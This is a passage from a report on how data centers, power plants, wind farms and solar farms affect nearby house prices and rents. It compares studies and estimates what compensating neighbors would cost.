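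How often a plant runs may matter too. In the draft, rents fell by 4.5 percent near plants that produced more than 15 percent of their maximum possible output and hardly at all near those that produced less. A plant that rarely runs looks the same as a busy one, so this suggests tenants mind the noise, exhaust and traffic more than the view. House buyers may feel differently, and the pylon study suggests the view can matter a lot.

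The evidence on emissions is mixed. Davis's draft found similar losses upwind and downwind of new plants, most of which burned gas. Wind direction mattered more for coal plants. Rivera and Loveridge found larger gains when they accounted for which homes the wind had exposed to the plants. After the German closures, prices fell 8.1 percent upwind but only 2.2 percent downwind, presumably because cleaner air offset some of the economic damage.

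The land's previous use should also affect the loss, although these studies do not test this directly. Davis looked only at new sites, so his estimates may be too high for an expansion of an existing plant. The factory closures suggest that a data center on an old factory site would lower prices less than one on farmland, because houses near a closed factory are often cheap already. Even if the further loss is small, the neighbors may have lived with the old factory for decades without compensation.

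### What applies to data centers

Davis's estimates are most useful for data centers that generate their own power from gas. Most plants in his sample burned gas, and half had a capacity of 275 megawatts or less. For homes within two miles of a data center with a gas plant of that size, a 3 to 7 percent loss in value is a reasonable first guess, though it could be too low if the cooling equipment adds much noise.

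A data center with only backup generators has far lower chimney emissions than a power plant that runs every day. Rarely used power plants have only a small effect on rents, which suggests that occasional generator tests might not lower rents much either. But the cooling equipment runs day and night, more like a busy plant. The pylon results apply directly wherever a data center needs a new overhead line, including to homes in towns that have no say over the data center and get none of its property tax.

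The toxic factory estimate is harder to apply to data centers. Some of the 11 percent loss must come from fear of chemicals, which would matter less at most data centers. Yet the loss was about as large around the factories with less toxic emissions, so much of it could come from living beside any large industrial building. Currie and colleagues' results don't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

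The German results apply least to data centers, which employ few people once construction ends. Closing a data center should not cause the kind of slump that follows when a lignite plant and its mine shut down, and opening one creates few permanent jobs to support house prices nearby.

Some of the people affected by data centers live far from one. Claims Journal's *AI Data Centers Are Forcing Dirty ‘Peaker’ Power Plants Back Into Service* (2025) describes the Fisk plant in Chicago, which has eight oil-fired units and stands behind a park with a playground. Fisk is a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high. Its owner had planned to retire it in 2026 but dropped that plan after data center demand pushed up power prices. If house prices near Fisk would have risen after it closed, its neighbors are losing that gain, and no data center developer has to bargain with them.

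A hundred homes worth $300,000 each would lose a total of $0.9 million to $2.1 million if prices fell 3 to 7 percent, and $3.3 million if they fell 11 percent. The distance over which prices fall can matter much more than the percentage. If those hundred homes are the only ones within half a mile of the site, a 5 percent loss limited to that area costs their owners $1.5 million. If the same loss extends to two miles and the housing density is the same, it affects 1,600 homes and costs $24 million.

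## House-price studies of wind farms

Wind farms are probably the best-studied modern facilities that bother their neighbors mainly through sight and sound. Turbines emit no smoke, so house prices near them are a better guide to the effects of living beside a humming data center than prices near a chemical plant are. Public records give each turbine's location and start date, and researchers can average over hundreds of sites. Brunner, Hoen and colleagues (2024), in *Commercial wind turbines and residential home values*, counted more than 70,000 turbines in the United States. The number of counties with a wind farm rose from 123 in 2005 to 687 in 2022.

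Most people support wind power in general, but those who live near a proposed wind farm often fight it. They object to the noise, the altered landscape and shadow flicker, the moving shadows of the blades. Norway stopped licensing new onshore wind farms from 2019 to 2022 because of local resistance (Andersen, Grimsrud and Lindhjem 2026, *The effect of wind power on residential property values in Norway*). By September 2025, 40 of Indiana's 92 counties had banned or otherwise impeded new wind farms (Faulk, Niekamp and Hicks 2026, *Indiana Renewables and the Residential Real Estate Market*).

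### The cost of seeing turbines

Because a hill can hide a wind farm from one street but not the next, Gibbons (2015), in *Gone with the wind*, could separate the effect of the view from other effects of living near turbines. He mapped which postcodes, groups of about 17 houses, had a view of each of 148 wind farms in England and Wales. Using sales from 2000 to early 2012, he then compared how prices changed in postcodes with and without a view once the turbines started running.

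Prices fell by 5 to 6 percent where turbines were visible within 2 kilometers, by just under 2 percent between 2 and 4 kilometers, and by 1 percent or less beyond that. Wind farms with 20 or more turbines lowered prices by 12 percent within 2 kilometers, though this estimate comes from fewer than a thousand observations. A hill might block noise as well as the view, but Gibbons calculated that a typical ten-turbine wind farm produces about 40 decibels at 1 kilometer, less than the background noise in an average home.

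Homes 4 to 8 kilometers away that could not see the turbines gained about 2 percent. Wind farm money may have benefited the area, or buyers who wanted to stay nearby may have bid up the homes without a view. In the second case, the price gap between homes with and without a view overstates the loss. The gap was about 8.5 percent within 2 kilometers, but that figure is imprecise because few homes there lacked a view.

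Gibbons used gaps in house prices to estimate that a household would pay about £600 a year to avoid seeing a small or average wind farm within 2 kilometers, and about £1,000 to avoid seeing a large one. Compensating every household within 4 kilometers for the view would cost about £14 million per wind farm, or roughly £5,000 for each of 2,800 households. Welsh wind farms each pay perhaps £21,000 a year into community funds. At 5 percent interest, those payments are worth a lump sum of £420,000, or 3 percent of the £14 million.

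Guo, Wenz and Auffhammer (2024), in *The visual effect of wind turbines on property values*, applied a similar design to home sales across the United States from 1997 to 2020. Having at least one turbine in view within 10 kilometers lowered a home's price by 1.1 percent on average. The loss reached 8 percent within 1.5 kilometers, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 percent. It disappeared at about 8 kilometers, where a turbine looks about as big as an aspirin tablet held at arm's length.

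The view of a data center should affect house prices over a much shorter distance than the view of a wind turbine. The hubs of American turbines averaged about 322 feet above the ground in 2021, and the blades reached higher, whereas the buildings in the Wake County plan were about 70 feet tall. Trees or a row of houses can hide a 70-foot building from people a few streets away.

### The cost of hearing them

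The noise estimates may be more useful for data centers. Jensen, Panduro and Lundhede (2013), in *The Vindication of Don Quijote*, studied 12,640 Danish homes that sold between 2000 and 2011 within 2.5 kilometers of a turbine. They modeled the view of turbines from each home and the turbine noise that reached it. A view of a turbine lowered a home's price by about 3 percent, and the loss shrank by about a quarter of a percentage point with every 100 meters of distance.

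Noise lowered the price further. IFRO's *Wind turbines influence house prices* (2014), the University of Copenhagen researchers' summary of the published article, puts the additional loss at 3 percent for 20 to 29 decibels and nearly 7 percent for 40 to 50 decibels. A house 800 meters from a turbine could lose 7 to 14 percent of its value in total.

A 3 percent loss at 20 to 29 decibels is surprising, since Gibbons considered even 40 decibels quieter than an ordinary living room. People in the countryside may notice faint sounds at night, when little else makes noise. But the estimated effect of noise may also include other effects of living close to a turbine.

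The Danish study also compared prices in different places rather than before and after turbines went up, so its estimated loss could include price differences that existed before the turbines. Guo and colleagues found that American homes that would later have turbines in view were already selling for 1 percent less than other homes nearby. In Norway, homes within 10 kilometers of future wind farms were already 1 to 10 percent cheaper than those farther away. For a data center that neighbors can hear but not see, 3 to 7 percent is a rough first guess at the loss in home value, and these earlier price gaps suggest it may be too high.

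The evidence conflicts on whether larger turbines lower house prices more than smaller ones. Brunner and colleagues report that Dröes and Koster (2016) found an average loss of 1.4 percent within 2 kilometers of Dutch turbines, with larger losses near bigger turbines and in urban areas. Later Danish and Dutch studies, including Dröes and Koster (2021), found losses of 3 to 7 percent. However, Brunner and colleagues found no sign in their own American data that the loss depended on turbine height or project size.

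### The fall and recovery around the announcement

House prices near a wind farm can fall years before it starts operating. Brunner and colleagues examined nearly 500,000 home sales from 2005 to 2020 near 428 American wind projects. They compared homes within a mile of the nearest turbine with homes 3 to 5 miles away, and measured price changes from the project's announcement rather than its opening. Prices in the two areas had moved together for the four years before the announcement.

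After the announcement, homes within a mile sold for 11 percent less on average than they otherwise would have. The loss reached about 15 percent after two years and lasted until construction ended, about four years after the announcement. Prices then recovered, and from the ninth year the loss was about 2 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Losses between 1 and 2 miles were much smaller, and homes more than 2 miles away had no measurable loss.

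The researchers repeated the analysis 1,100 times with imaginary wind farms in similar counties, and the results clustered around zero, so the fall is unlikely to be a coincidence. Its timing is less certain, because they had announcement dates for only 60 percent of the projects and assumed that the rest were announced four years before opening. The evidence of a recovery comes from older projects with generally smaller turbines, because the data end in 2020 and only projects announced by 2011 could have sales nine years later.

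Brunner and colleagues offer several explanations for the recovery. Buyers may fear the worst before they can see or hear the turbines, and the disruption of construction ends. People who like wind power or don't mind it may also move in. The neighbors who stayed may have suffered little lasting harm if fear caused the fall, but they may dislike the turbines as much as ever if new buyers caused the recovery.

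Guo and colleagues also found a recovery, but measured from the opening of the wind farm. Prices of homes with a view of turbines fell by more than 3 percent over three years, and the loss disappeared within the next seven. They think prices recovered because people get used to turbines. But they also found little effect from a county's first wind farm and larger losses from later ones, which is hard to explain if people mind turbines less over time.

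Prices followed a different pattern in Norway, where Andersen and colleagues studied about 167,000 home sales near 60 wind farms from 2010 to 2022. Prices within 2 kilometers hardly changed before construction, dipped slightly during it and fell mainly after the turbines started running. The estimated loss ranged from 4 to 14 percent, depending on the model. The researchers found no lasting recovery, though they had few sales from long after opening. Two studies they cite, which followed prices for seven and ten years after opening, found no recovery either. A data center's neighbors therefore cannot count on prices recovering, especially if the company keeps adding buildings.

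### Studies that find no loss

Most of the earlier American studies found no significant effect. Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined 24 wind farms in a 2011 study and 61 in a 2013 study. The 2013 study included more than 50,000 home sales, but only 1,198 of the homes were within a mile of a current or future turbine, and Gibbons notes that only about 300 of those sold after construction.

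The 2013 study's estimates included some sizable losses, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish them from zero. A Canadian study by Vyn and McCullough had the same problem, with only 18 home sales within a kilometer of the turbines after they were built.

Ben Hoen, who led the Berkeley Lab studies, later worked with Brunner on the study of 428 projects. This time, with about 20,000 sales within a mile, they found the 11 percent loss. Even with that many sales, the margin of error ran from about 3 to 17 percent, so Hoen could easily have missed a loss of that size in his earlier data.

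Newer Indiana research, from 2026, has similar limits. Faulk and colleagues summarize two reports, one on wind farms and one on large solar farms, that use home sales from 2004 to 2024. The reports found no statistically significant loss in home prices near either kind of farm. In eastern Indiana, homes within a mile of a turbine sold for an estimated 11.5 percent less than homes 3 to 5 miles away, but there were too few sales to rule out chance. The estimate is nearly the same as the national figure from Brunner and colleagues.

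Faulk and colleagues' year-by-year estimates are even less precise. For the first year after turbines began operating in eastern Indiana, the margin of error runs from a 29 percent fall in nearby prices to a doubling. They suggest that the permitting process may have limited the harm, which is possible, but the margins are too wide to tell.

The solar estimates are more informative. Estimated losses for homes within half a mile of an Indiana solar farm were between 0.4 and 1.4 percent, depending on the model, and none was statistically significant. In one model, the margin of error for the first year after opening was from an 8 percent loss to a 4 percent gain, so a very large average loss is unlikely. One test suggested a 6 percent loss near the larger solar farms, but this result did not hold up in further checks.

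The effect of solar farms on house prices varies by place. Faulk and colleagues cite studies that found significant losses in house prices in North Carolina and New Jersey but not in California or Connecticut. In other studies they cite, rural homes within a mile of a solar farm sold for 2 to 6 percent less. Solar panels are low and nearly silent, so these losses suggest that some buyers pay to avoid living beside industrial equipment of any kind.

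The table collects the main estimates for wind farms.

| Place and effect | Distance | Price change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, visible turbines | Within 2 km (1.2 miles) | −5% to −6% | Gibbons |
| England and Wales, 20 or more visible turbines | Within 2 km | −12% | Gibbons |
| Denmark, view only | Within 2.5 km (1.6 miles) | About −3% | Jensen and colleagues |
| Denmark, noise only | Within 2.5 km | −3% to −7% | Jensen and colleagues |
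| Netherlands, nearby turbines | Within 2 km | −1.4% | Dröes and Koster, in Brunner and colleagues |
| United States, visible turbines | Within 10 km (6.2 miles) | −1.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| United States, visible turbines | Within 1.5 km (0.9 mile) | Up to −8% | Guo and colleagues |
| United States, after announcement | Within 1 mile | −11% | Brunner and colleagues |
| Norway, after opening | Within 2 km | −4% to −14% | Andersen and colleagues |
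| Eastern Indiana, after opening | Within 1 mile | −11.5%, not significant | Faulk and colleagues |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in distance. The two national American studies found losses of 1 percent and 11 percent. The smaller figure, from Guo and colleagues, is an average for all homes within 10 kilometers that can see a turbine. Only about 3 percent of the sales within 10 kilometers were within 1.5 kilometers, where the loss reached 8 percent. Guo and colleagues also compared homes that could see turbines with nearby homes that could not, so their estimate excludes the effect of any noise that reached both groups. Brunner and colleagues used a more distant comparison group, so their estimate includes the effect of noise.

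The setting seems to matter too. In the study of 428 projects, homes within a mile lost 15 percent of their value in counties in metropolitan areas of at least 250,000 people, and less than 1 percent elsewhere. Most of the turbines in those metropolitan counties stand on the edges of cities, where residents may have paid extra for open country. Indiana's wind farms are all in rural areas, as were many in the early American studies, which may help explain why researchers found so little effect on prices.

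A moderate loss for rural neighbors is still quite possible, because the margin of error on the rural estimate is about 9 percentage points either way. The solar studies that found losses in rural areas found none in cities, the reverse of the pattern for wind. A developer who proposes a data center on farmland therefore cannot use the wind studies to show that the neighbors' houses will keep their value.

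The estimates also depend on the starting date. The Indiana year-by-year estimates start from the year before the first turbines opened, so they leave out any earlier fall in prices and would count a recovery from it as a gain. Gibbons had no announcement dates, so he thinks his estimates are probably too low.

Payments can also make price losses look smaller than they are. In Norway, developers often buy the most exposed houses before construction, and those deals never appear in open-market sales records. Andersen and colleagues think this may be why they found a smaller loss within 1 kilometer than between 1 and 2 kilometers. Landowners who lease their fields for turbines may also be happy to live beside the turbines.

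Home values across a community rise by about 3 percent once a wind farm starts running, according to UConn Today's *With Commercial Wind Comes Rising Community Home Values, UConn Researcher Finds*, which describes *Uplifting winds* (Hoen, Brunner and Schwegman, 2025). The rise comes from the local taxes that wind farms pay, which let governments cut other taxes or spend more on schools and services. Homes near and far from the turbines share that gain, so it is compatible with an 11 percent loss for homes within a mile.

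### Compensating owners who sell early

If data centers follow the pattern of the 428 American projects, who gets paid could depend on when a scheme measures the loss. In a market where other prices stay flat, a $300,000 house within a mile of the site would sell for $255,000 two years after the announcement and $294,000 nine years after it. An owner who had to move for a job after two years would lose $45,000, and a buyer who stayed until the ninth year would gain $39,000.

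A scheme that measured the loss in the ninth year would pay that buyer $6,000. One that compared prices just before and after the opening might show no loss. In both cases, the family that lost $45,000 would get nothing. The scheme should therefore use prices from before the first public news as its baseline and let people who have already sold make a claim.

Paying the owners of a hundred such houses $45,000 each, to cover the largest fall in price, would cost $4.5 million, though most of them would never sell at the low price. Compensating only those who sell before the opening would cost less. At the usual moving rate of 5 to 9 percent a year, 20 to 36 of the hundred households would sell in four years, and paying them the same amount each would cost $0.9 million to $1.6 million. The cost would be higher if the offer persuaded more people to leave.

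That payment covers only the early fall in prices. Households that stay would still need compensation for the noise, which nobody can measure until the equipment is running. Denmark usually settles payments to wind farm neighbors before construction, and a court later effectively doubled one award, according to Plesner's *Compensation for wind turbine noise* (2014).

Brunner and colleagues suggest cutting property taxes for the homeowners nearest a wind farm, from its announcement until some years after it opens, and funding the cut with the wind farm's taxes. But most of that revenue arrives after the wind farm opens, when prices are already recovering. A county that wanted to help early sellers near a data center would have to borrow against future revenue or make the developer pay in advance. It would also need a way to recover the money if the developer canceled the project.

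## House-price studies of data centers

Nearly all the studies of house prices near data centers date from 2025 or 2026. Their estimates range from a loss of about 7 percent to a gain of about 5 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from which data centers the researchers studied, how far away the homes were, and whether they measured price changes from the announcement or from the opening.

### A national study of announcements

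The most informative study, *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (Schlauch and Greenhill, 2026), combines a new database of American data centers with records of home sales. Over the five years after a large data center was announced, homes within 3 miles of it sold for an average of 3 percent less than they otherwise would have. Homes within a mile sold for 7.2 percent less.

The study compared sales near newly announced data centers with sales in similar areas where developers announced a data center later. Developers eventually chose both groups of areas, so both probably had the power lines, roads and land they look for. An ordinary suburb might have none of these, and its prices might have been following a different trend even before the announcements. The comparison could still mislead if developers tended to pick declining areas first.

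If homes are spread evenly, an average loss of 3 percent within 3 miles and 7.2 percent within the first mile implies a loss of about 2.5 percent between 1 and 3 miles. The average loss within two miles would be roughly 4 percent, so the earlier guess based on power plants was reasonable, though this is near the low end of the 3 to 7 percent that Davis found around new plants.

The losses lasted at least five years. That doesn't rule out a later recovery like the one near American wind farms, which took about nine years.

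Before 2021, nearby house prices fell mainly when a data center started operating. For data centers announced more recently, almost the entire fall came at the announcement. Schlauch and Greenhill consider this change consistent with growing public awareness of the harms. A study that compares prices just before and just after a recent data center opens could therefore miss most of the loss.

Schlauch and Greenhill found larger losses near hyperscale and high-capacity data centers, in urban locations, and near the first large data center in an area. The losses near wind farms were also concentrated in metropolitan counties. Later data centers may lower prices less because the people who mind them most have already left, or because buyers already think of the area as industrial. The measured loss for neighbors of a second data center could then be small even if its fans are as loud as the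 first one's.

Schlauch and Greenhill estimate the nationwide loss in housing wealth at $20.6 billion. If the affected homes were worth $350,000 each and lost 3 percent of their value, there would be about two million of them.

### Large data centers and small ones

*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu 2026), a Princeton thesis on Virginia and Texas, also found that the size of the data center mattered. Liu compared price changes within 1.5 miles of newly completed data centers with those 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect across all the data centers was too small to distinguish from zero.

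That average combines different results for small and large sites. Prices didn't measurably change near small data centers, which are typically colocation sites, where many customers rent space in one building. Prices fell by about 1.3 to 1.8 percent near mid-size and large purpose-built data centers. That is about $4,550 to $6,300 on a $350,000 house.

Rents near the larger data centers fell by a similar percentage. Tenants pay for what a place is like now, whereas buyers also pay for what they expect it to become. If data centers had set off a lasting local boom, rents nearby should have risen. Liu therefore thinks the fall reflects a present nuisance.

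Liu's estimates are much smaller than Schlauch and Greenhill's, which imply a loss of roughly 4.5 percent within 1.5 miles if homes are spread evenly. One likely reason is that Liu measured the effect of completion, and prices near recent data centers may have fallen before then. Another is that the comparison homes may have lost value too. Parts of Virginia have many data centers, so a house 5 to 10 miles from one may be close to another.

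A third study found losses over a much wider area, but its results are known only from a secondary report for real-estate agents, The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). According to The Close, the opening of a hyperscale data center lowered nearby house prices by 6.8 percent, and the effect faded beyond about 14 kilometers (8.7 miles). The study found little sign of a similar effect near other large data centers.

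The 6.8 percent is close to what Schlauch and Greenhill found within a mile, but the distances are hard to reconcile because fan noise does not carry 14 kilometers. Buyers that far out might worry about new power lines or further data centers, but higher electricity bills would affect near and far homes alike. Hyperscale companies may also have chosen districts where prices were already going to grow more slowly. Without the study's estimates at each distance, we cannot tell whether homes 10 kilometers away lost 5 percent or almost nothing.

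### Studies that find no loss

In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, homes closer to data centers sell for more. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* describes an analysis of 2023 home sales by Terry Clower and Keith Waters, which found this pattern for single-family homes, townhouses and condos. According to The Close, the analysis took account of each property's characteristics and location.

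This is weak evidence that data centers are harmless, because it covers only one year and includes no earlier prices for comparison. Most of the region's data centers are near Dulles Airport, or near a highway and a smaller airport at Manassas. George Mason University explains that data centers tend to go where roads, utilities and access to jobs are good. Home buyers want the same things, so a house near Dulles might have sold for even more without the data centers.

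A regional trend can hide lower house prices right next to a data center. Prices might rise steadily from 15 miles away to 1 mile away because of better access to jobs, then fall in the last half mile because of noise. A model that estimates one average effect of distance would show only the rise.

Waters also suggested that the result may be partly due to good planning and to data centers being in places most people don't know about. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, a well-hidden data center probably lowers house prices less than a conspicuous one.

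Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* describes a study, commissioned by the company Sabey Data Centers, of four large data centers in four Indiana counties. Researchers used Zillow data from 2021 to 2026 to track the values of single-family homes within 1.5 miles of the centers before, during and after construction. They found no significant difference between those homes and others in the surrounding market.

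Unlike the Virginia analysis, the study compares prices before and after. But it covers only four sites, so one unusual neighborhood could change the average a lot. Averaging over 1.5 miles would also dilute a loss limited to the closest homes. If the data were Zillow's automated estimates instead of sale prices, they might also understate a local loss, because such estimates rely partly on sales of similar homes in the wider area. A developer seeking approval also has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong.

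The real-estate website Realtor.com found that home prices near data centers of at least 50 megawatts rose by about 1 percent in the first year after opening, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* The gain was gone by the second year. Realtor.com warned that future data centers may differ from those it studied. Its analysis measured price changes from the opening, so it would miss any fall when a data center was announced.

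The largest gain was in the Netherlands, where van Tilburg's master's thesis at the University of Groningen used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that homes near a data center rose in price by 5.27 percent on average after it was developed. Van Tilburg thinks this may show that Dutch planning policy can work. Good planning could limit the harm, but it is hard to see why a data center would itself make nearby homes more attractive. More likely, data centers went to areas where jobs, roads or housing demand were growing anyway.

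### Gains across whole counties

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) studied how data centers affect average house prices across a county. It compared about 2,000 American counties over periods that started in 1995 and ended in 2005, 2010, 2015 or 2020, and measured the growth of data centers by their revenue. Between 1995 and 2020, each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue (one unit on a logarithmic scale) went with an extra 17.7 percentage points of house-price growth. Prices in the average county rose by 109 percent over those 25 years.

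Data centers may simply go to counties that are already growing. To deal with this, Alvarez and colleagues used instruments. An instrument is something that makes data centers more likely to come to a county but doesn't affect its house prices in any other way. For a county c and a period h, they used two:

Fiber instrument = −log(distance from c to the nearest long-haul fiber node) × growth of Chinese data center revenue in h

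College instrument = c's share of the US urban college population in 1980 × growth of data center revenue in h in the rest of the world, excluding the United States and China

The researchers first used the instruments to predict how much each county's data centers would grow, then tested whether house prices rose more in counties with higher predicted growth. The idea is that rising world demand for computing brings more data centers to places with good fiber connections and educated workers, and that no single American county can influence growth in China.

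But growth abroad is the same for every county in a given period, so multiplying the distances by it doesn't change which counties are closest to fiber. The method therefore works only if fiber access and the 1980 college population are unrelated to other causes of house-price growth. That is doubtful, since cities with many educated people in 1980 have probably gained well-paid jobs of many kinds since then, and some of those cities restrict building.

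The size and timing of the estimated effects add to the doubt. The estimated effect was largest in the period to 2005, at 23.9 percentage points, when only 3 percent of counties had a data center and American house prices were near the peak of a boom. In another version of the calculation, having any data center raised a county's house-price growth by 77 percentage points, an increase that a few server buildings are unlikely to have caused.

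Alvarez and colleagues also compared counties only with others in the same state, which reduced the 17.7 points to 13.6. This controls for booming states such as California, but not for the tendency of educated cities to outgrow the rest of their state.

In a revised version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both instruments. The new ones identify places where the terrain made long-distance fiber routes cheap to build, and places where data centers could connect to the fiber at an access point. They combined these with the growth of large facilities outside the United States. The new instrument did not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centers. It probably would have if it merely picked out places that always grew faster. They still found lasting increases in house prices, along with higher electricity prices and water use. That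 makes a gain in the county average more believable, though the original 17.7 points may still be far too high.

Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used a different method to study a smaller group of 93 counties that got their first large data center (more than 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. For each county, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without large data centers that together matched the host county's history before its data center arrived. For example, if a mix of 40 percent of one county and 60 percent of another matched that history, the same mix could be used to estimate how the host county might have developed without a data center.

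In Bahar and Wright's paper, house prices in the host counties rose by 2.0 percent relative to the synthetic controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes a modest increase of 2 to 5 percent. Bahar and Wright's paper also reports that wages rose by about 3 percent, while the Brookings article reports no change. Higher wages would be one reason for house prices to rise, so this disagreement makes the gain in prices uncertain too.

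Bahar and Wright left out established hubs such as Northern Virginia, so their results are more relevant to a county deciding whether to accept its first large data center. About half of the 93 counties later attracted more data centers, and the estimates include the effects of those too.

Rural counties may not get the growth that could raise their house prices. According to Georgia Tech, Yue and Zeng found that the wider gains in jobs and wages hardly appeared in these counties, where a data center often employs fewer than 100 permanent workers and buys many specialized services from elsewhere. Rural unemployment fell slightly. A rural council should therefore be wary of promises that growth will make up for any loss near the site.

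A broader study, however, found that home prices grew more slowly in communities with data centers. The Close describes this June 2026 working paper but doesn't say how much slower the growth was. The paper is probably *When data centers arrive* by Ao, Cao and colleagues, which *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites. This result is also known only from The Close's report, so it is hard to weigh against the others.

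Even if house prices do rise across a county, not everyone benefits. Alvarez and colleagues point out that higher prices may help owners but raise costs for renters and people who hope to buy. If rents also rose by 2 percent, a tenant who pays $1,800 a month would pay $432 more a year. That tenant may live nowhere near the data center and could not cite a fall in house value as evidence of a loss.

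### What real-estate agents report

Real-estate agents see how buyers react, but they disagree about the effect of data centers. In the National Association of Realtors' 2026 report *Is there a data center effect on real estate*, 25 percent of the agents surveyed thought that a nearby data center had a positive effect on home values, and 22 percent thought it had a negative one. These are opinions, and agents may remember unusual sales more clearly than typical ones. Many may also be comparing neighborhoods that already differed in other ways.

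The National Association of Realtors' report also compares housing markets with and without data centers, but the association warns that correlation does not show cause. According to its press release, *There's no single data center effect on housing markets, NAR report finds* (2026), 92 percent of American counties have no mapped data centers. Loudoun and Prince William counties in Northern Virginia have about 19 percent of the total, so a simple national comparison would depend heavily on one prosperous suburban area.

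Agents were more positive about commercial property. About 22 percent said that a nearby data center had raised commercial values by more than 10 percent. Such increases benefit people who own land a developer might want, and they are often not the people who live near the data center.

### Why the estimates differ

| Homes studied | Effect measured from | Price change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
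| Within 1 mile of large US data centers | Announcement | −7.2% | Schlauch and Greenhill |
| Within 3 miles of large US data centers | Announcement | −3% | Schlauch and Greenhill |
| Near US hyperscale data centers, fading beyond 14 km (8.7 miles) | Opening | −6.8% | Study described by The Close |
| Within 1.5 miles of mid-size and large data centers, Virginia and Texas | Completion | −1.3% to −1.8% | Liu |
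| Within 1.5 miles of all data centers, Virginia and Texas | Completion | Not significant | Liu |
| Within 1.5 miles of four Indiana data centers | Before construction | No significant difference | Bisnow |
| Northern Virginia, 2023 sales | No earlier prices | Higher closer in | George Mason University |
| Near US data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Opening | About +1%, gone by second year | Realtor.com, in Atlanta Agent Magazine |
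| Near Dutch data centers | Development | +5.27% | van Tilburg |
| Whole US counties | First large data center | +2.0%, not significant | Bahar and Wright |

Differences in data center size explain part of the disagreement. Averaging small colocation buildings with hyperscale campuses can hide lower house prices near the campuses. Many older data centers are small, so past national averages may understate the effect of the campuses companies are planning now.

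Distance matters at least as much, because county averages don't show losses near the site. Suppose a data center adds 2 percent to the value of every home in a county, as Bahar and Wright's uncertain estimate suggests, but its noise and appearance take 7.2 percent off homes within a mile. A $350,000 house across the road would gain $7,000 and lose $25,200, for a net loss of $18,200, while a similar house ten miles away would gain $7,000. Studies that find county-wide gains and studies that find losses near the site could therefore both be right.

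Lower property taxes could have the same effect as growth, but there is little evidence that data centers lower them. Atlanta Agent Magazine reports that effective property tax rates in communities with large data centers dipped in the first two years after opening and rose after the third, from 1.73 to 1.85 percent, while rates in comparison communities fell slightly. The increase would cost the owner of a $350,000 house $420 a year. The data centers may not have caused it, but homeowners can't count on lower tax bills.

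A study's starting date also matters, because Schlauch and Greenhill's results suggest that most of the loss near recent projects comes at the announcement. Few of the other studies start before the announcement, and the Northern Virginia analysis has no earlier prices.

Schlauch and Greenhill's study therefore deserves the most weight for a new large data center, and 7.2 percent is a reasonable first estimate of the loss in house prices within a mile. The loss could be larger if the data center burns gas for its own power, and smaller if it is well hidden or stands among other data centers. In the countryside, the percentage loss may be smaller, but rural neighbors are less likely to gain from growth.

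### How much the choice of study changes the bill

Small differences between the studies can greatly change what a developer would owe. For example, a district might have 1,500 homes within 1.5 miles of a planned hyperscale data center and 40,000 within 14 kilometers, each worth $350,000.

Suppose the homes within 1.5 miles lose 1.5 percent, in the middle of Liu's range, and nobody else loses anything. Each owner loses $5,250, and the total is:

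1,500 × $350,000 × 1.5% = $7.9 million

For the 6.8 percent study, one has to assume how the loss shrinks with distance, because The Close doesn't give the study's own figures. A simple assumption is that the loss is 6.8 percent at the site and falls in a straight line to zero at 14 kilometers:

loss at r kilometers = 6.8% × (1 − r/14)

If homes are spread evenly within 1.5 miles of the site and evenly across the rest of the district, the average loss is about 6.0 percent for the 1,500 closest homes and 2.2 percent for the other 38,500. The closest homes lose about $32 million and the others about $290 million, for a total of roughly $320 million.

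That is about 40 times $7.9 million. The higher percentage quadruples the bill for the closest homes, and counting homes out to 14 kilometers multiplies it by another ten. Nine-tenths of the money would go to people who live more than 1.5 miles from the data center.

The result also depends on how far the loss is assumed to extend. The bill would be $952 million if every home within 14 kilometers lost the full 6.8 percent, but $36 million if the loss stopped at 1.5 miles (2.4 kilometers).

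Schlauch and Greenhill's estimate falls in between. If homes are spread in the same way, about 5,000 are within 3 miles, and an average loss of 3 percent would total about $53 million.

| Assumed loss | Homes affected | Average loss per home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% within 1.5 miles | 1,500 | $5,250 | $7.9 million |
| 3% on average within 3 miles | About 5,000 | $10,500 | $53 million |
| 6.8% at the site, falling to zero at 14 km | 40,000 | About $8,000 | $320 million |
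| 6.8% everywhere within 14 km | 40,000 | $23,800 | $952 million |

Bahar and Wright put the typical cost of a hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion. For a $1 billion campus, the $7.9 million bill would add less than 1 percent to the cost, and the $53 million bill about 5 percent. A developer could probably afford either. The $320 million bill would add almost a third, enough to make many developers look for a site with fewer people nearby.

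The $53 million seems the best starting point because it comes from the strongest study and doesn't depend on a guess about homes 14 kilometers away. But it should not be divided equally. About 670 of the homes would be within a mile of the site, where a 7.2 percent loss would cost each owner $25,200, or $17 million in total. Owners of the other 4,400 or so would lose about $8,300 each. Equal payments of $10,500 would give most households more than they lost but cover less than half the losses of those within a mile.

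## Measured noise, air pollution and water use, and what they cost

House prices leave out much of the harm that buyers can't see or that reaches people in other counties. Engineers can measure noise, exhaust and water use directly, so a contract can include limits that a town can check. Putting a dollar value on those measurements is harder, and the values can overlap with the loss in house prices. A scheme that paid a household for the noise and for the full fall in its home's value would pay for the noise twice.

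### How loud a hum is

The decibel scale is logarithmic:

level in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(sound intensity ÷ intensity of the faintest audible sound)

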